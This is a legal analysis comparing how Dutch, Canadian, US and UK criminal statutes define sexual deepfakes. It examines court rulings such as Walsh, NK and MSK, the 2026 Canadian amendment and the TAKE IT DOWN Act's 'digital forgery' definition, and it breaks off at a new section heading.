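In 2022 a Dutch journalist discovered a pornographic video in which someone had put her face over an actress's. *Strafbaarstelling van seksuele deepfakes* (Goudsmit Samaritter, Aksay and Oerlemans, 2023) describes the resulting prosecution as the first under article 139h for fake pornography of this kind. It may not have been the first, because a minister's written answer to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2022) cites a March 2021 conviction in The Hague for making a sexual deepfake.

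On 2 November 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that "image" includes a deepfake if a sensible person could not, at first sight, tell it from a real one. *Deepfake pornografie* (Goudsmit Samaritter, 2024) notes that neither the article nor any record of its passage, including the explanatory memorandum, mentions deepfakes. In Colorado, legislators' failure to contemplate the technology counted against the prosecution, but it did not stop the Amsterdam court from reading "image" to include deepfakes, because nothing in the word's ordinary meaning requires a camera. Goudsmit Samaritter accepts that deepfakes would have fitted less easily if the court had defined an image as a moment captured from reality.

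The comparison is somewhat unfair to Colorado, because the Dutch article is much newer than the 1998 amendment and deepfakes were already in the news when parliament debated it. A trial court's ruling is also weaker authority than a supreme court's. Still, on the same facts, prosecutors using Colorado's old list would have had to explain how an altered video was a faithful reproduction.

The word "image" also had drawbacks. Before the ruling, nobody could be sure that it covered deepfakes, and police regularly advised victims to report defamation instead. Goudsmit Samaritter objects that defamation is a poor fit because it treats appearing in a sexual picture as something shameful that a person is accused of. The judges also had to add a limit that the text lacks, excluding obvious collages with visible cut edges or mismatched shadows. A general noun can still apply after the technology changes,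 but the legislature leaves courts to decide its limits.

### Why a long list fails

Colorado's old definition lists eight kinds of media and four means of reproduction and then adds the word "other", but it covers less than a legislator might reasonably think. Judges commonly read general words at the end of a list as limited to things of the same kind as the examples, a rule lawyers call *ejusdem generis*. If a lease prohibits "dogs, cats, rabbits or other animals", a tenant could argue that it allows a goldfish. The Colorado Supreme Court did not cite the rule by name, but it reasoned in much the same way when it inferred fidelity from the listed media.

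Adding examples can make this worse, because eight camera-based examples look more like a deliberate restriction than two, which might share that feature by coincidence. Colorado's legislators added "digitally" to their list in 1998, and "livestream" was almost certainly not in the 1979 version. Each addition covered a new way to capture, copy or transmit a scene, but none covered a picture of something that had not happened.

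New Jersey's list has the same weakness. The media it names all suggest a camera, and it ends with "any other reproduction", the concept that defeated the Colorado prosecution. A New Jersey judge need not follow the Colorado decision, but a defence lawyer would cite it.

One example that differs from the rest can broaden a statutory list more than several similar ones. If Colorado's list had included "drawing", the court could not have said that every item faithfully captures a visual image. England's definition of a pseudo-photograph gives computer graphics as its only example of a method, so even a judge who limited "otherwise howsoever" to similar methods would have to include synthetic pictures. A list that ends with "other image" is also broader than one that ends with "other reproduction", which requires an original.

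## "Recording" and the expectation of privacy in Canadian law

When Canada's Parliament made sharing intimate images a crime, it defined them using one general noun, "recording", made by any means, rather than a closed list of media. Prosecutors later convinced judges that this definition covered a live video call, but failed to convince them that it covered a picture of a wife's head on another body or nudes that a man had made with AI.

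### The definition in section 162.1

Parliament created the offence in section 162.1 of the Criminal Code in 2014, after the suicides of Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, whose intimate images had circulated online. The section took effect on 9 March 2015. Criminal Law Notebook's *Distribution of Intimate Images (Offence)* lists what prosecutors must prove: that the accused published, distributed, transmitted, sold, made available or advertised an intimate image of a person, and knew that the person had not consented or was reckless about whether they had. The maximum sentence was five years, and conduct that served the public good was a defence.

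Under subsection (2), an intimate image had to be a "visual recording of a person made by any means", such as a photograph, film or video. The person had to be nude, exposing the genitals, anal region or breasts, or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The person also had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the recording was made and when the offence was committed, as the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *R v Downes* (2023).

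The two privacy tests make sense for authentic images. Suppose a woman poses nude for her partner at home and later publishes the picture on her own website. She had an expectation of privacy when her partner took the picture, but she may have given it up before anyone else forwarded it. However, the wording assumes that a device captured the person at a particular moment, in circumstances a court can examine. "Made by any means" does not remove that assumption, because it describes how someone may make a recording without defining what a recording is.

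### A live video call

The earliest of the three disputes was over whether unsaved video is a recording. *FaceTime ruling against the intention of the law* (Kari, 2018) reported on the trial of Patrick Walsh in Toronto. A nineteen-year-old woman testified that he forced her to have sex and afterwards pointed his phone at her during a FaceTime call with his friends, while she was naked and vomiting. The jury convicted him of sexual assault, but the judge ruled for the defence on the image charge in September 2018. FaceTime streams video without automatically saving it, so the judge held that there was no "visual recording".

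The prosecutor had warned that this reading would exempt anyone who used a live webcam to show a victim to the public. One lawyer Kari interviewed doubted that the ruling was technically correct, since a phone must capture an image before it can send it.

In *R v Walsh* (2021), the Ontario Court of Appeal held that the call was a recording. According to a later summary by the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia, the appeal judges found nothing in section 162.1 to suggest that an image must be reproducible. Such a requirement would have tied the offence to outdated technology and undermined Parliament's purpose.

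Two years earlier, in *Trinchi*, the same court had relied on the difference between watching someone live and making a permanent image. A woman had agreed to appear naked on a video call, and the man took screenshots. According to the lawyers' association CAN-TECH Law, the court found that she could reasonably expect him not to, because a permanent image raises the risk that other people will see it. The two rulings are compatible because *Trinchi* was about what a person on a live call can expect, where permanence matters, whereas *Walsh* was about whether an offence that includes "transmits" among its verbs covers a live transmission.

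In *Walsh*, the court kept "recording", a word that describes a process, useful after the technology had changed, but the facts made this easier. A camera had captured a real naked woman, and the only new element was that the phone did not keep the picture. The court did not have to decide whether something can be a recording if no device captured what it shows.

### A wife's head on another body

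That question arose in *R v NK* (2025), which some reports call *R v Kapoor*. According to CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit a crime*, a husband sent pictures of his wife to an unknown man over Snapchat. In one, she wore only a bra. In another, someone had digitally placed her head on a naked body that was not hers.

Justice Brian Puddington of the Ontario Court of Justice ruled that neither picture was an intimate image. The picture of the wife in a bra did not show enough nudity, a gap Parliament later addressed by adding the words "nearly nude". The other picture was fake, so it did not show the wife's own nude body or breasts. He thought Parliament would not have used the phrases "the person" and "his or her" in the definition if it had meant to include fakes.

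This reasoning hardly depends on the word "recording". If Parliament had written "image" instead and kept the rest, the husband could have made the same argument. The verb "is" was also a problem, because the old text covered a person who "is nude", and the wife was not nude in any scene the picture captured.

Puddington's other argument is weaker. He cited the Online Harms Act, a government bill that lapsed in 2025, as an apparent acknowledgment by Parliament that the existing offence did not address fake images. The bill would have required social media companies to deal with intimate content, including convincing fakes, but it would not have amended section 162.1. A government might well write a new definition for platform duties without having any view on the existing offence.

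### AI-made nudes of former schoolmates

Between November 2023 and February 2024, a man in Halifax searched social media for women who had attended his high school. He altered their pictures with nudification tools and sent the results, some to the women shown and some to other people. He had already pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture, so the trial in *R v MSK* (2026) concerned only the charge under section 162.1. The lawyers agreed on the facts and called no witnesses.

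They also agreed that the pictures met the definition's nudity requirement, the point on which the prosecution had lost in *NK*. The judge still had to decide whether the pictures were visual recordings of a person and whether the women had the necessary expectation of privacy.

The prosecutor relied on *Walsh*, arguing that "by any means" called for a broad reading and that the pictures qualified because they identified real people. The prosecutor also argued that the offence was meant to protect dignity and sexual integrity, which the man had violated. If altering an image took it outside the offence, the prosecutor asked, where would a court draw the line, and would a photoshopped fingernail be enough?

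The defence conceded that a visual recording need not be a photograph, film or video. But it argued that a camera captures a picture whereas generative AI creates one, and that Parliament could not have had such tools in mind in 2014. It also argued that *Walsh* had been a small step, because FaceTime was only a new use of familiar video technology, while including AI-made images would amount to legislating. The distinction from *Walsh* is convincing. The argument about Parliament's intent is less so, because people were already editing photographs in 2014 and the legal question is much the same whether they use AI or ordinary editing software.

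### The privacy tests applied to a fake

On privacy, the judge agreed with the prosecution. The main authority was *R v Jarvis* (2019), in which the Supreme Court interpreted the separate offence of voyeurism. It asked whether the person was in circumstances where she would reasonably expect not to be the subject of the kind of observation or recording that took place. The Supreme Court gave nine factors to consider, without treating the list as complete:

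- the person's location
- whether the accused observed or recorded
- the person's awareness or consent
- the manner of the observation or recording
- its content
- any rules that governed it
- the relationship between the two people
- the purpose
- the personal attributes of the person observed or recorded

Most of the factors the judge discussed favoured the women. They had not consented and did not know about the pictures until he distributed them. He had made the pictures in secret, they looked real, and they showed the most private parts of the body. The women were young and had posted ordinary clothed photographs, and the judge thought they could reasonably expect that nobody would turn these into nudes. The judge declined to infer a sexual purpose because the agreed facts did not include one.

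Three Supreme Court judges in *Jarvis* had preferred a simpler test: whether the accused reduced the person's control over her image and infringed her sexual integrity. The women met that test too. The judge concluded that they had a reasonable expectation of privacy both when the man created the pictures and when he sent them, provided that the pictures were recordings.

The judge reached this result by treating the making of the fake as the "time of the recording". The prosecution would have had a much harder case if the judge had used the time of the original snapshot, because the women were clothed and later made the pictures available online. The judge did not discuss location, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the women were not in any place where the accused observed them. This approach turns the expectation of privacy into an expectation about what other people will do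 with one's likeness. The idea is attractive, but it takes the test far from the circumstances of a recording.

### "Representation" and "recording"

The Criminal Code already contained a term that fits synthetic images better than "recording". Section 163.1, on sexual images of children, covers a photographic, film, video "or other visual representation". *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes* (Dunn, 2024) reads this as covering both real and artificial images and cites Photoshop cases from as early as 2010. Judges have since sentenced at least two men under section 163.1 for material that included deepfakes. Both had pleaded guilty, so nobody contested the definition.

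A painting can represent a battle that the painter never saw, but it would be strange to call it a recording of the battle. Parliament used "recording" in section 162.1 even though a neighbouring section had the broader word "representation", which gives the defence a strong textual argument. The Nova Scotia judge called the difference notable but did not return to it in the final reasons.

### What the court made of Bill C-16

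The judge gave more weight to Bill C-16, a pending bill that would extend the offence to synthetic images, and took it as a sign that the old text had a gap. The judge quoted a member who said in January 2026 that "a gap exists in the law today", and the prosecutor accepted that the bill did not help the prosecution's case. The judge also mentioned two earlier bills and a parliamentary committee's 2024 recommendation to add deepfakes to the definition.

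All this is good evidence of what politicians believed from 2024 to 2026, but a poor guide to what Parliament enacted in 2014. Two of the speeches the judge quoted were wrong even about the bill under debate, describing it as dealing with the creation of deepfakes when it covered only sharing them and threatening to share them. *Canada's new proposed law to outlaw explicit deepfakes* (2026), a post on the lawyer's blog privacylawyer.ca, noted that making one for personal use would remain outside the offence.

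### The holding and the charges that remained

On 9 March 2026, the judge acquitted the man of the intimate-image charge. The judge agreed that nothing in section 162.1 expressly requires an image to be real, but held that a court could not extend the section to an image with "a nude body entirely generated by AI" and a real person's identifiable face. The judge relied on the evidence that Parliament saw a gap and on the principle of fair notice. The judge reasoned that courts can adapt a statute to gradual change, but that generative AI had brought "monumental" change.

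That last point proves little, because the importance of a technology does not determine whether a particular picture is a recording. The picture in *NK* raised a similar problem merely by placing one person's head on another's body. The notice argument is better, though this man could hardly have thought his conduct lawful, given his guilty pleas.

Those pleas also mean that the gap was partial, since harassment and obscenity law covered some of what he did, and the judge described the women as victims. But these offences are unreliable substitutes for section 162.1. At the time, harassment required proof that the victim feared for her safety, which is easier to show when a man sends a fake to the woman herself than when he passes it to a stranger. In *NK*, the wife learned of the images only because the couple's daughter found them on his phone, according to The White Hatter, an online-safety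 group. A conviction under section 162.1 also let a judge restrict the offender's internet use and order him to pay the victim's costs of removing the image.

### The warning of 2013

A working group had anticipated part of this problem in a report to Canada's justice ministers, Justice Canada's *Cyberbullying and the non-consensual distribution of intimate images* (2013). According to the Nova Scotia court, the group worried that altered images could give the accused an easy defence, and advised that "the offence should not require that the image be unaltered". It also wanted the person shown to be real and identifiable, and would have excluded cartoons and other creative works that did not affect that person's privacy.

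Parliament followed this advice literally, since section 162.1 did not require that an image be unaltered. But the working group had described something for drafters to leave out, and leaving it out did not establish that the section covered altered images. An explicit statement would have been clearer, such as the one in British Columbia's 2023 civil statute, which applies "whether or not the image has been altered in any way" and covers a person who "is or is depicted as" nude.

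The debates the court quotes do not explain why Parliament added no such words. The working group may have had a smaller problem in mind. An "easy defence" suggests a man who changes the background or removes a tattoo in an authentic nude of his former partner, shares it, and then claims that the law no longer applies. The old definition probably covered that picture, since it still showed her own body, so the drafters could have thought no extra words were needed. Giving her a different body is another kind of alteration, and the passage the court quotes does not distinguish the two.

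Even British Columbia's wording may not reach an image that a program generates from scratch. According to the blog privacylawyer.ca, it does not. Dunn thinks courts could reasonably include such images, because an AI tool needs original pictures of a person to produce a likeness, but she accepts that some courts might refuse. The statute also keeps the requirement of an expectation of privacy at the time of the recording, which caused difficulties in *MSK*.

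### Dunn and Diab

The Nova Scotia judge considered the views of two law professors who disagreed about the old offence. Before any court had decided whether it covered synthetic images, Dunn concluded that, on a plain reading, it appeared to cover only authentic ones. Robert Diab accepted that plain reading but thought it produced results arbitrary enough to justify departing from strict construction.

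Diab gave two examples. A man should not be able to escape liability by doctoring a nude picture of his partner before posting it and then saying the body is not hers. And if the law punishes someone for sharing a grainy picture of a barely recognisable person, it seems arbitrary to exempt a doctored picture that looks entirely convincing.

The first example is persuasive for an authentic nude with minor changes, but it does not cover *MSK*, where the man started from clothed photographs. The second does cover *MSK*, because it compares what viewers see rather than where the picture came from. It is hard to rebut as an argument about what the law should be, but a grainy picture is still a recording of the person, and the statute used the word "recording". A court interpreting a statute purposively can choose among the meanings its text allows, and Diab had conceded that the ordinary meaning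 was against him.

The judge followed the narrower reading and cited the academic debate as a reason for hesitating to include AI-made images. This is awkward for prosecutors, because scholars who point out a possible gap to get it closed may make it easier for a court to find one.

### The 2026 amendment

Parliament had several years' notice of the problem of sexual deepfakes. A 2021 brief from a research centre at Western University called for explicit offences covering them, and the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner drew attention to the brief in 2023. Andrea Slane, a legal studies professor, told CP24 that an amendment to the Criminal Code alone would probably have passed quickly, but that larger bills such as the Online Harms Act attracted opposition for other reasons.

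Bill C-16 became the *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) on 18 June 2026. For authentic images, it still requires a visual recording and an expectation of privacy both when the recording was made and when the offence was committed. A new paragraph (b) adds a "visual representation" that shows an identifiable person "who is depicted as" nude, nearly nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. The depiction must be likely to be mistaken for a visual recording of that person.

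In the new wording, "representation" removes the obstacle in *MSK*, and "depicted as" removes the one in *NK*, because the body no longer has to be the victim's own. Paragraph (b) has no privacy test, so courts need not determine when a scene that never happened was recorded. Manitoba had already taken this approach in its civil statute. Dunn explains that the statute's test is whether it is reasonable to suspect that the person would not have consented to the fake image.

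The new paragraph still refers to process, requiring that the representation be made "by any electronic or mechanical means, including by means of artificial intelligence ...". The bill as first introduced, quoted in the privacylawyer.ca post, did not mention AI, so Parliament added the reference later. The addition was probably unnecessary, since AI software is plainly electronic, but it should prevent any argument that Parliament had only older editing tools in mind.

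The new paragraph requires that an image be made by "electronic or mechanical means", so an exceptionally realistic drawing by hand would seem to fall outside it. Section 163.1, by contrast, applies "whether or not" someone used such means, so a pencil drawing can qualify. The practical gap is small because few offenders could draw that realistically and most viewers would not mistake the result for a photograph. A defendant might still use the requirement to dispute an image's origin, although this would do little for anyone who had made a convincing fake on a computer.

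The amendment took effect on 18 July 2026, too late for the women in Halifax. Justice Canada's backgrounder on the *Protecting Victims Act* says the previous offence "does not apply to sexual deepfakes". Any prosecutor who brings an older deepfake case under section 162.1, perhaps in a province where no appeal court has ruled, will have to argue against the government's description of the law.

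## Defining synthetic images: named technologies and tests of realism

A legislature that wants an offence to cover synthetic images has to define them. Some legislatures have named the technology, some have specified which pictures the fake must be made from, and others define the images by how real the result looks or what it appears to show. The choice matters most for borderline images, such as a watermarked fake or a clumsy composite.

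### The fakes that New York law did not cover

Patrick Carey, of Long Island, was the New York man who put former schoolmates' faces into pornography. He used ordinary photographs from the women's social media accounts, many taken in high school or middle school. Donnelly (2024), the district attorney whose office prosecuted him, wrote that Carey used widely available mobile editing software. NBC New York reported that he posted the results with the women's names, addresses and phone numbers, and encouraged other users to threaten them.

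Making a fake sexual image was not a crime in the state, as Donnelly explained in LI Herald's *Donnelly proposes new legislation following Seaford man's sentencing for 'deepfake' porn*. Carey pleaded guilty to promoting a sexual performance by a child and to other charges, including aggravated harassment. A judge sentenced him to six months in jail and ten years' probation, according to Long Island Business' *Seaford Man Sentenced to Jail and 10 Years' Probation as Sex Offender*.

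The charge involving a child depended on a single item, which Mohlin calls a video and Inside Edition's *Authorities Say 40 Teenage Girls' Innocent Selfies Were Turned Into Deepfake Pornography* describes as a real naked image of an underage victim. If Inside Edition is right, the state's image laws covered only that real picture and not the ones Carey faked.

New York has since extended its intimate-image offence to images created or altered by "digitization". The statute defines this as realistically altering an image with pictures of "a person other than the person depicted" or with computer-generated images. That fits Carey's method, because he used other women's bodies. But the definition depends on which images were used to make the fake, and Vermont adjusted the wording so that pictures of the victim would count too.

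Iowa and Virginia require the opposite, that the offender used the victim's own image. This requirement is hard to apply when someone types a famous person's name into an image generator and uploads nothing. Prosecutors might have to rely on the pictures that the developer used to train the model, which the user never saw. Mohlin expects that future tools may produce a recognisable likeness from a description, without any picture of the victim.

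### Naming the technology in Texas and Delaware

Mohlin counts four states that use the word "deepfake" or "deep fake" in their criminal statutes: Delaware, Louisiana, Minnesota and Texas. Texas is the most instructive because it had to rewrite its definition within two years.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1361* (2023) prohibited producing or electronically distributing a sexual "deep fake video" of someone without their consent. It defined the term as a video "created with the intent to deceive" that appeared to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality".

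The sponsor's statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) explains the choice of "video" by describing deepfake pornography as a likeness inserted into a video, which is how the original deepfakes of 2017 worked. But nudification tools also produce still pictures. Williams (2024), in *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms*, pointed out that a young woman whose Instagram photo was turned into an explicit image would probably have a legal remedy in California but not in Texas.

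The requirement of an intent to deceive left a second gap, because someone who posts fakes to a forum for fakes is not trying to fool anyone. The Texas definition was also too broad, because it did not mention software. Mohlin tests it on Kanye West's 2016 video for *Famous*, which showed realistic naked wax figures of celebrities. The video could fit the definition, although few people would call a wax figure a deepfake.

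A court might use the ordinary meaning of "deepfake" to exclude the wax figures, but people disagree about that meaning. The word comes from "deep learning", the use of many-layered neural networks, and some people reserve it for images made that way, which would exclude a fake made by hand in a photo editor.

Texas legislators considered several fixes to the statute in 2025. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025), a think tank, described a proposal to replace the "narrow application" of "a video" with "visual material". The Texas Legislature's *House Bill 449 Senate Amendments Section-by-Section Analysis* shows that the House version of another bill would have added a separate definition of "deep fake image" that kept the intent to deceive. The Senate preferred the single word "media". The House's approach would have closed the gap people were complaining about but left the statute dependent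 on a list of formats.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441*, in force since 1 September 2025, adopted the term "deep fake media". The term covers a visual depiction created or altered by software, AI or any other technological means, if a reasonable person would find it indistinguishable from an authentic depiction. The legislature dropped the requirement of intent to deceive and provided that a label or disclaimer is no defence.

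Some of the old problems remain in the new Texas text. It defines "visual depiction" with a list that includes "videotape" and ends with "other visual recording", and the Canadian prosecution failed because of the word "recording". Texas probably avoids that result because its list also includes "digital image". The definition still requires the person to be "performing an action", so a defendant could argue that a woman who merely appears naked is not performing one. That argument should fail because the offence separately covers images with computer-generated intimate parts, but the legislature could have prevented it by deleting "performing an action".

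Delaware's definition is even more specific about technology, covering images made with "generative adversarial network techniques or other digital technology". In a generative adversarial network, one program makes fakes while another tries to spot them, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell which images are fake. This was the main way to make deepfakes when they first appeared, but diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, have since overtaken it. Mohlin fears that courts will limit "other digital technology" to similar kinds of machine learning and so exclude ordinary photo editing. That may be too pessimistic, since "digital technology" is a broad phrase. But naming one technique adds nothing to the statute's coverage and gives defendants an argument for reading it narrowly.

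### "Digital forgery", clause by clause

In the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Congress called a synthetic intimate image a "digital forgery" and defined the term by combining a broad description of how the image is made with a test of realism.

The image must be an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable individual. Congress borrowed the quoted term from a 2022 statute that lets victims sue, and that borrowing later caused problems.

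The definition covers only images that someone created using software, machine learning, artificial intelligence or "any other computer-generated or technological means". The last item is so broad that, as Mohlin observes, the list hardly limits the definition. The word "forgery" and the Act's separate offence for authentic images make it unlikely that the definition covers ordinary phone pictures, although software helps create them and a literal reading would include them.

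The means include "adapting, modifying, manipulating, or altering an authentic visual depiction". Because this is only an example, the definition covers both a doctored photograph and an image generated without an original. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the offender started with, as they would in New York or Iowa.

The last part of the definition is a test of realism. The image must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual" "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". The reasonable person is a hypothetical ordinary viewer, so it should not matter whether the victim's friends knew the image was fake or a forensic laboratory could detect it. "As a whole" presumably stops a defendant from relying on a single flaw, such as a badly drawn finger.

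When a forgery that meets the definition depicts an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without the person's consent and either intended or caused harm. What the image depicts must not be a matter of public concern, and the person must not have voluntarily exposed it in a public or commercial setting. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as police work, medicine and legal proceedings. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the person shown is a minor.

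### "Shows, or appears to show" in the United Kingdom

England and Wales at first deliberately excluded synthetic images. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* made it an offence to disclose a "private and sexual" photograph or film in order to cause distress. Its unusually detailed provisions on altered and combined images excluded any that were private or sexual only because of the changes, such as a nude made from a clothed snapshot.

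A face swap needed a further exclusion, because the original pornographic picture was already sexual. The Act therefore also excluded any image in which the victim appeared in the sexual scene only because of the alteration. An authentic nude with a changed background still counted, so Parliament had prevented the "easy defence" that worried Canada's working group. The rule was clear, but it left nearly all deepfakes lawful under the Act.

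According to the College of Policing, the Online Safety Act 2023 repealed that offence and introduced new ones for sharing or threatening to share an image that "shows, or appears to show" a person in an intimate state. The wording appears in *The Law and Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Images ('Deepfakes')*, a guide from the British online-safety charity SWGfL. "Photograph" and "film" now include an image "made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way" that "appears to be a photograph or film".

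The definition uses "appears" twice, so the image must look like a photograph and must look as if it shows the victim in an intimate state. Neither test requires anyone to believe that the scene took place. Parliament had used much the same idea for indecent images of children since 1994, so it already had the wording when it wrote the 2015 exclusions.

Scotland used the phrase "shows, or appears to show" earlier, in its Abusive Behaviour and Sexual Harm Act of 2016. SWGfL explains that an altered photograph can still fall within the Scottish offence. That clearly helps with a face swap, but less clearly with a picture generated entirely by software, because there may be no altered photograph.

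Northern Ireland's definition still excludes altered and synthetic images, according to SWGfL, although the Department of Justice has consulted on changing it. A man who shares a convincing fake of his former partner can therefore commit an intimate-image offence in Glasgow or Liverpool but not in Belfast.

### Five hard cases

The table shows the likely result for five images under four wordings. The results are based on the texts alone, because courts have not ruled on most of these questions. They apply where the other elements of each offence are present and, for Texas in 2023, where the first three images are videos.

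| Image | Texas 2023 | Texas 2025 | TAKE IT DOWN Act | England and Wales now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing fake with a visible "FAKE" watermark | Probably not covered | Covered | Doubtful | Covered |
| Convincing fake with a caption saying "AI" | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| Crude composite with obvious edges | Doubtful | Not covered | Not covered | Doubtful |
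| Painting that looks like a photograph | Not covered | Doubtful | Doubtful | Covered |
| Authentic nude, lightly retouched | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but by which offence? | Covered |

Under the federal Act, the reasonable person views the image "as a whole", including any watermark, so the defence can argue that nobody would mistake a watermarked image for an authentic picture. A caption is weaker evidence because it is outside the image.

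Mohlin thinks the TAKE IT DOWN Act probably allows a defence based on disclaimers. The DEFIANCE Act, an earlier bill to let victims of forgeries sue, had a similar definition but stated that labels made no difference, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act left that statement out. The omission is some evidence of what Congress meant, but courts are often reluctant to infer much from a different bill that never became law.

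States disagree on whether a disclaimer should matter. Louisiana excludes a recording with a clear disclosure visible throughout, while Florida and Texas rule out disclaimers as a defence. Their rule is better for intimate images because a watermark does little to help the woman shown, and anyone who shares the image later can crop it out.

Crude composites fail any test that requires an image to be indistinguishable from an authentic one. The result in England is harder to predict. A court decided that two pieces of photograph taped together did not look like a photograph, but a digital composite with one bad edge might still look like one.

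England's phrase "in any other way" covers paintings. In the United States, a painter would commit the offence only by putting the picture online, which would require photographing or scanning it. Prosecutors could argue that the resulting file was made by technological means, and the defence would reply that the artist had already created the depiction by hand.

Texas's deepfake offence does not cover a retouched photograph if the body is the victim's own and the scene took place, but the state has a separate offence for authentic images. Under the federal Act, removing a blemish literally "alters" an authentic depiction, so the result could be a digital forgery. Prosecutors could also charge it as an authentic image, but they would have to prove different things. English prosecutors do not have to decide which kind of image it is, because one offence covers both.

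### How "indistinguishable" will age

As generators improve, more fakes become indistinguishable from photographs, so a statute with this test will cover more images every year without amendment. By contrast, most of the wordings that failed covered a smaller share of abusive images as technology improved.

Growing suspicion among viewers is a bigger problem for California's slightly different test, which covers an image only if it "would cause a reasonable person to believe" that it is authentic. Mohlin argues that there are already so many sexual fakes of some celebrities that a reasonable person would not believe them. If people come to distrust every nude picture online, this test could exclude even perfect fakes, and the most frequently targeted women would lose protection first.

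"Indistinguishable", which has a history in US law on sexual images of children, should work better because people who suspect every picture still cannot tell a particular fake from an authentic one. That inability is often why they are suspicious. But a defendant can try to use an image's context to argue that the test is whether viewers would believe the image was real. In January 2024, sexual fakes of Taylor Swift in implausible settings drew more than 45 million views on the social network X. Viewers could have worked out from the settings that the images were fake, however realistic the rendering was.

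The same argument could arise for websites that specialise in fakes. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized sites that had published forged nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Visitors to such sites may well assume that everything on them is fake. The better reading is that the Act's test applies to the image, not the website, because its wording concerns how the "depiction" looks.

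Viewers also learn to notice the typical mistakes of older generators, so a fake that was convincing in 2023 may look obvious to a jury in 2027. Courts should therefore ask how it would have looked to a reasonable person when the defendant published it, although the Act does not specify this.

England's test largely avoids these difficulties because a viewer who knows that an image is synthetic can still agree that it appears to be a photograph.

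Mohlin attributes realism requirements partly to copying. California's criminal definition closely resembles the one in its election law, where a fake does harm by deceiving voters. A sexual fake can humiliate someone even if nobody believes it. This is a good objection to tests of belief, although damage to a person's reputation depends partly on whether people are fooled.

Requiring realism also excludes cartoons. Indiana's definition covers sexual images made with software or "other digital editing tools" and does not require them to look real. Mohlin notes that it would apply to a digital version of a 1984 magazine cartoon showing Henry Kissinger having sex with the globe. Mohlin proposes a statute that requires a realistic depiction, does not require that it could pass as authentic, and expressly rules out disclaimers. This is close to the English position.

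### The cost of separate rules

The Congressional Research Service counts seven intimate-image offences in the TAKE IT DOWN Act: three for authentic images and four for forgeries.

If an image of an adult is authentic, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was obtained or created; if it is a forgery, they must show a lack of consent. The maximum sentence for publishing is the same for both, but the maximum for threatening to publish is 18 months for a forgery of an adult and two years for an authentic image. A blackmailer may never show the victim the picture, so prosecutors may not know whether it was authentic or forged, or whether it existed.

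Prosecutors must also prove that the victim did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting, a requirement that seems to have been copied from the offence for authentic images without much thought. That makes sense for a photograph, but a forgery depicts something that never happened. If the victim is an adult performer, the defence might argue that she has already exposed her body commercially, even though she never took part in the scene shown.

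Many offenders use both authentic and AI-generated images. James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Act, received 15 years for crimes that involved both, as well as threats of violence, as Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence is far above the Act's maximum for a single offence.

Separate terms have also created doubt about whether two other provisions cover synthetic images. The 2022 law lets people sue over the disclosure of an "intimate visual depiction" but does not mention synthetic images. The takedown section of the 2025 Act uses the same term and does not mention digital forgeries.

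The Congressional Research Service sets out two readings of the Act. On the first, "intimate visual depiction" and "digital forgery" are separate categories, because courts usually assume that Congress uses different terms for different things. Victims of forgeries then could not sue under the 2022 law, and platforms would not have to remove forgeries on request. On the second, intimate visual depictions include digital forgeries. The Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, and it adds the word "authentic" to the heading of the other offence, which would be unnecessary if the general term already excluded fakes.

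The second reading is more convincing, at least for takedowns. The Act's full name refers to "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites", so it would be strange if websites could leave deepfakes up. The first reading would also require a platform to work out within 48 hours whether a picture was authentic, even though the Act defines a forgery as something a reasonable person cannot tell from an authentic picture.

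The argument is weaker for the 2022 law, which Congress left unamended. In August 2025 the National Association of Attorneys General said it was unsettled whether the law applies to forgeries. It also noted that the DEFIANCE Act, which would guarantee the right to sue, had stalled in the House of Representatives. Congress could have prevented the dispute by adding "including a digital forgery" to both provisions.

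### Objections to the Act's scope

Most criticism of the Act concerns takedowns. A platform that ignores a valid request risks penalties from the Federal Trade Commission, but one that removes a lawful picture in good faith is protected from liability. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative both compared the Act unfavourably with US copyright law. Copyright law penalises false claims and lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, while the Act does neither.

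Opponents also argued that the takedown section could lead to the removal of lawful images because it lacked the criminal offences' exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern. In a memorandum to the House, Slade Bond (2025), a former Justice Department official, called this a misunderstanding. He pointed out that the Act's definitions also apply to the takedown section, and that the 2022 law they come from has exceptions for both kinds of material.

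Bond is right that the term is defined, but his answer on the exceptions is doubtful. The exception he cites for commercial pornography limits the right to sue under the 2022 law and is not part of that law's definition of an intimate visual depiction. The 2025 Act borrows only the definition. A better defence is that the takedown duty applies only to images published without consent. That excludes consensual pornography in principle, although a platform may have no quick way to verify a report.

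In *Government AI regulation could censor protected speech online*, an article for the free-speech group FIRE, Kauer worries that words such as "humiliate" and "arouse" are subjective and that platforms will remove family beach photographs. Those words appear only in the offences involving minors, and they apply only to images that already meet the definition of an intimate visual depiction, which an ordinary beach photograph does not. Overcautious removal by platforms is a more serious risk, because a moderator with a deadline may not read the definition closely.

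Kauer also argues that existing laws are often adequate, citing a New Jersey school district that brought AI-made nudes under its bullying policy. But the district had to amend the policy to mention AI, and did not do so until a year after boys at one of its schools had circulated such pictures.

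## Defining "intimate" and "identifiable"

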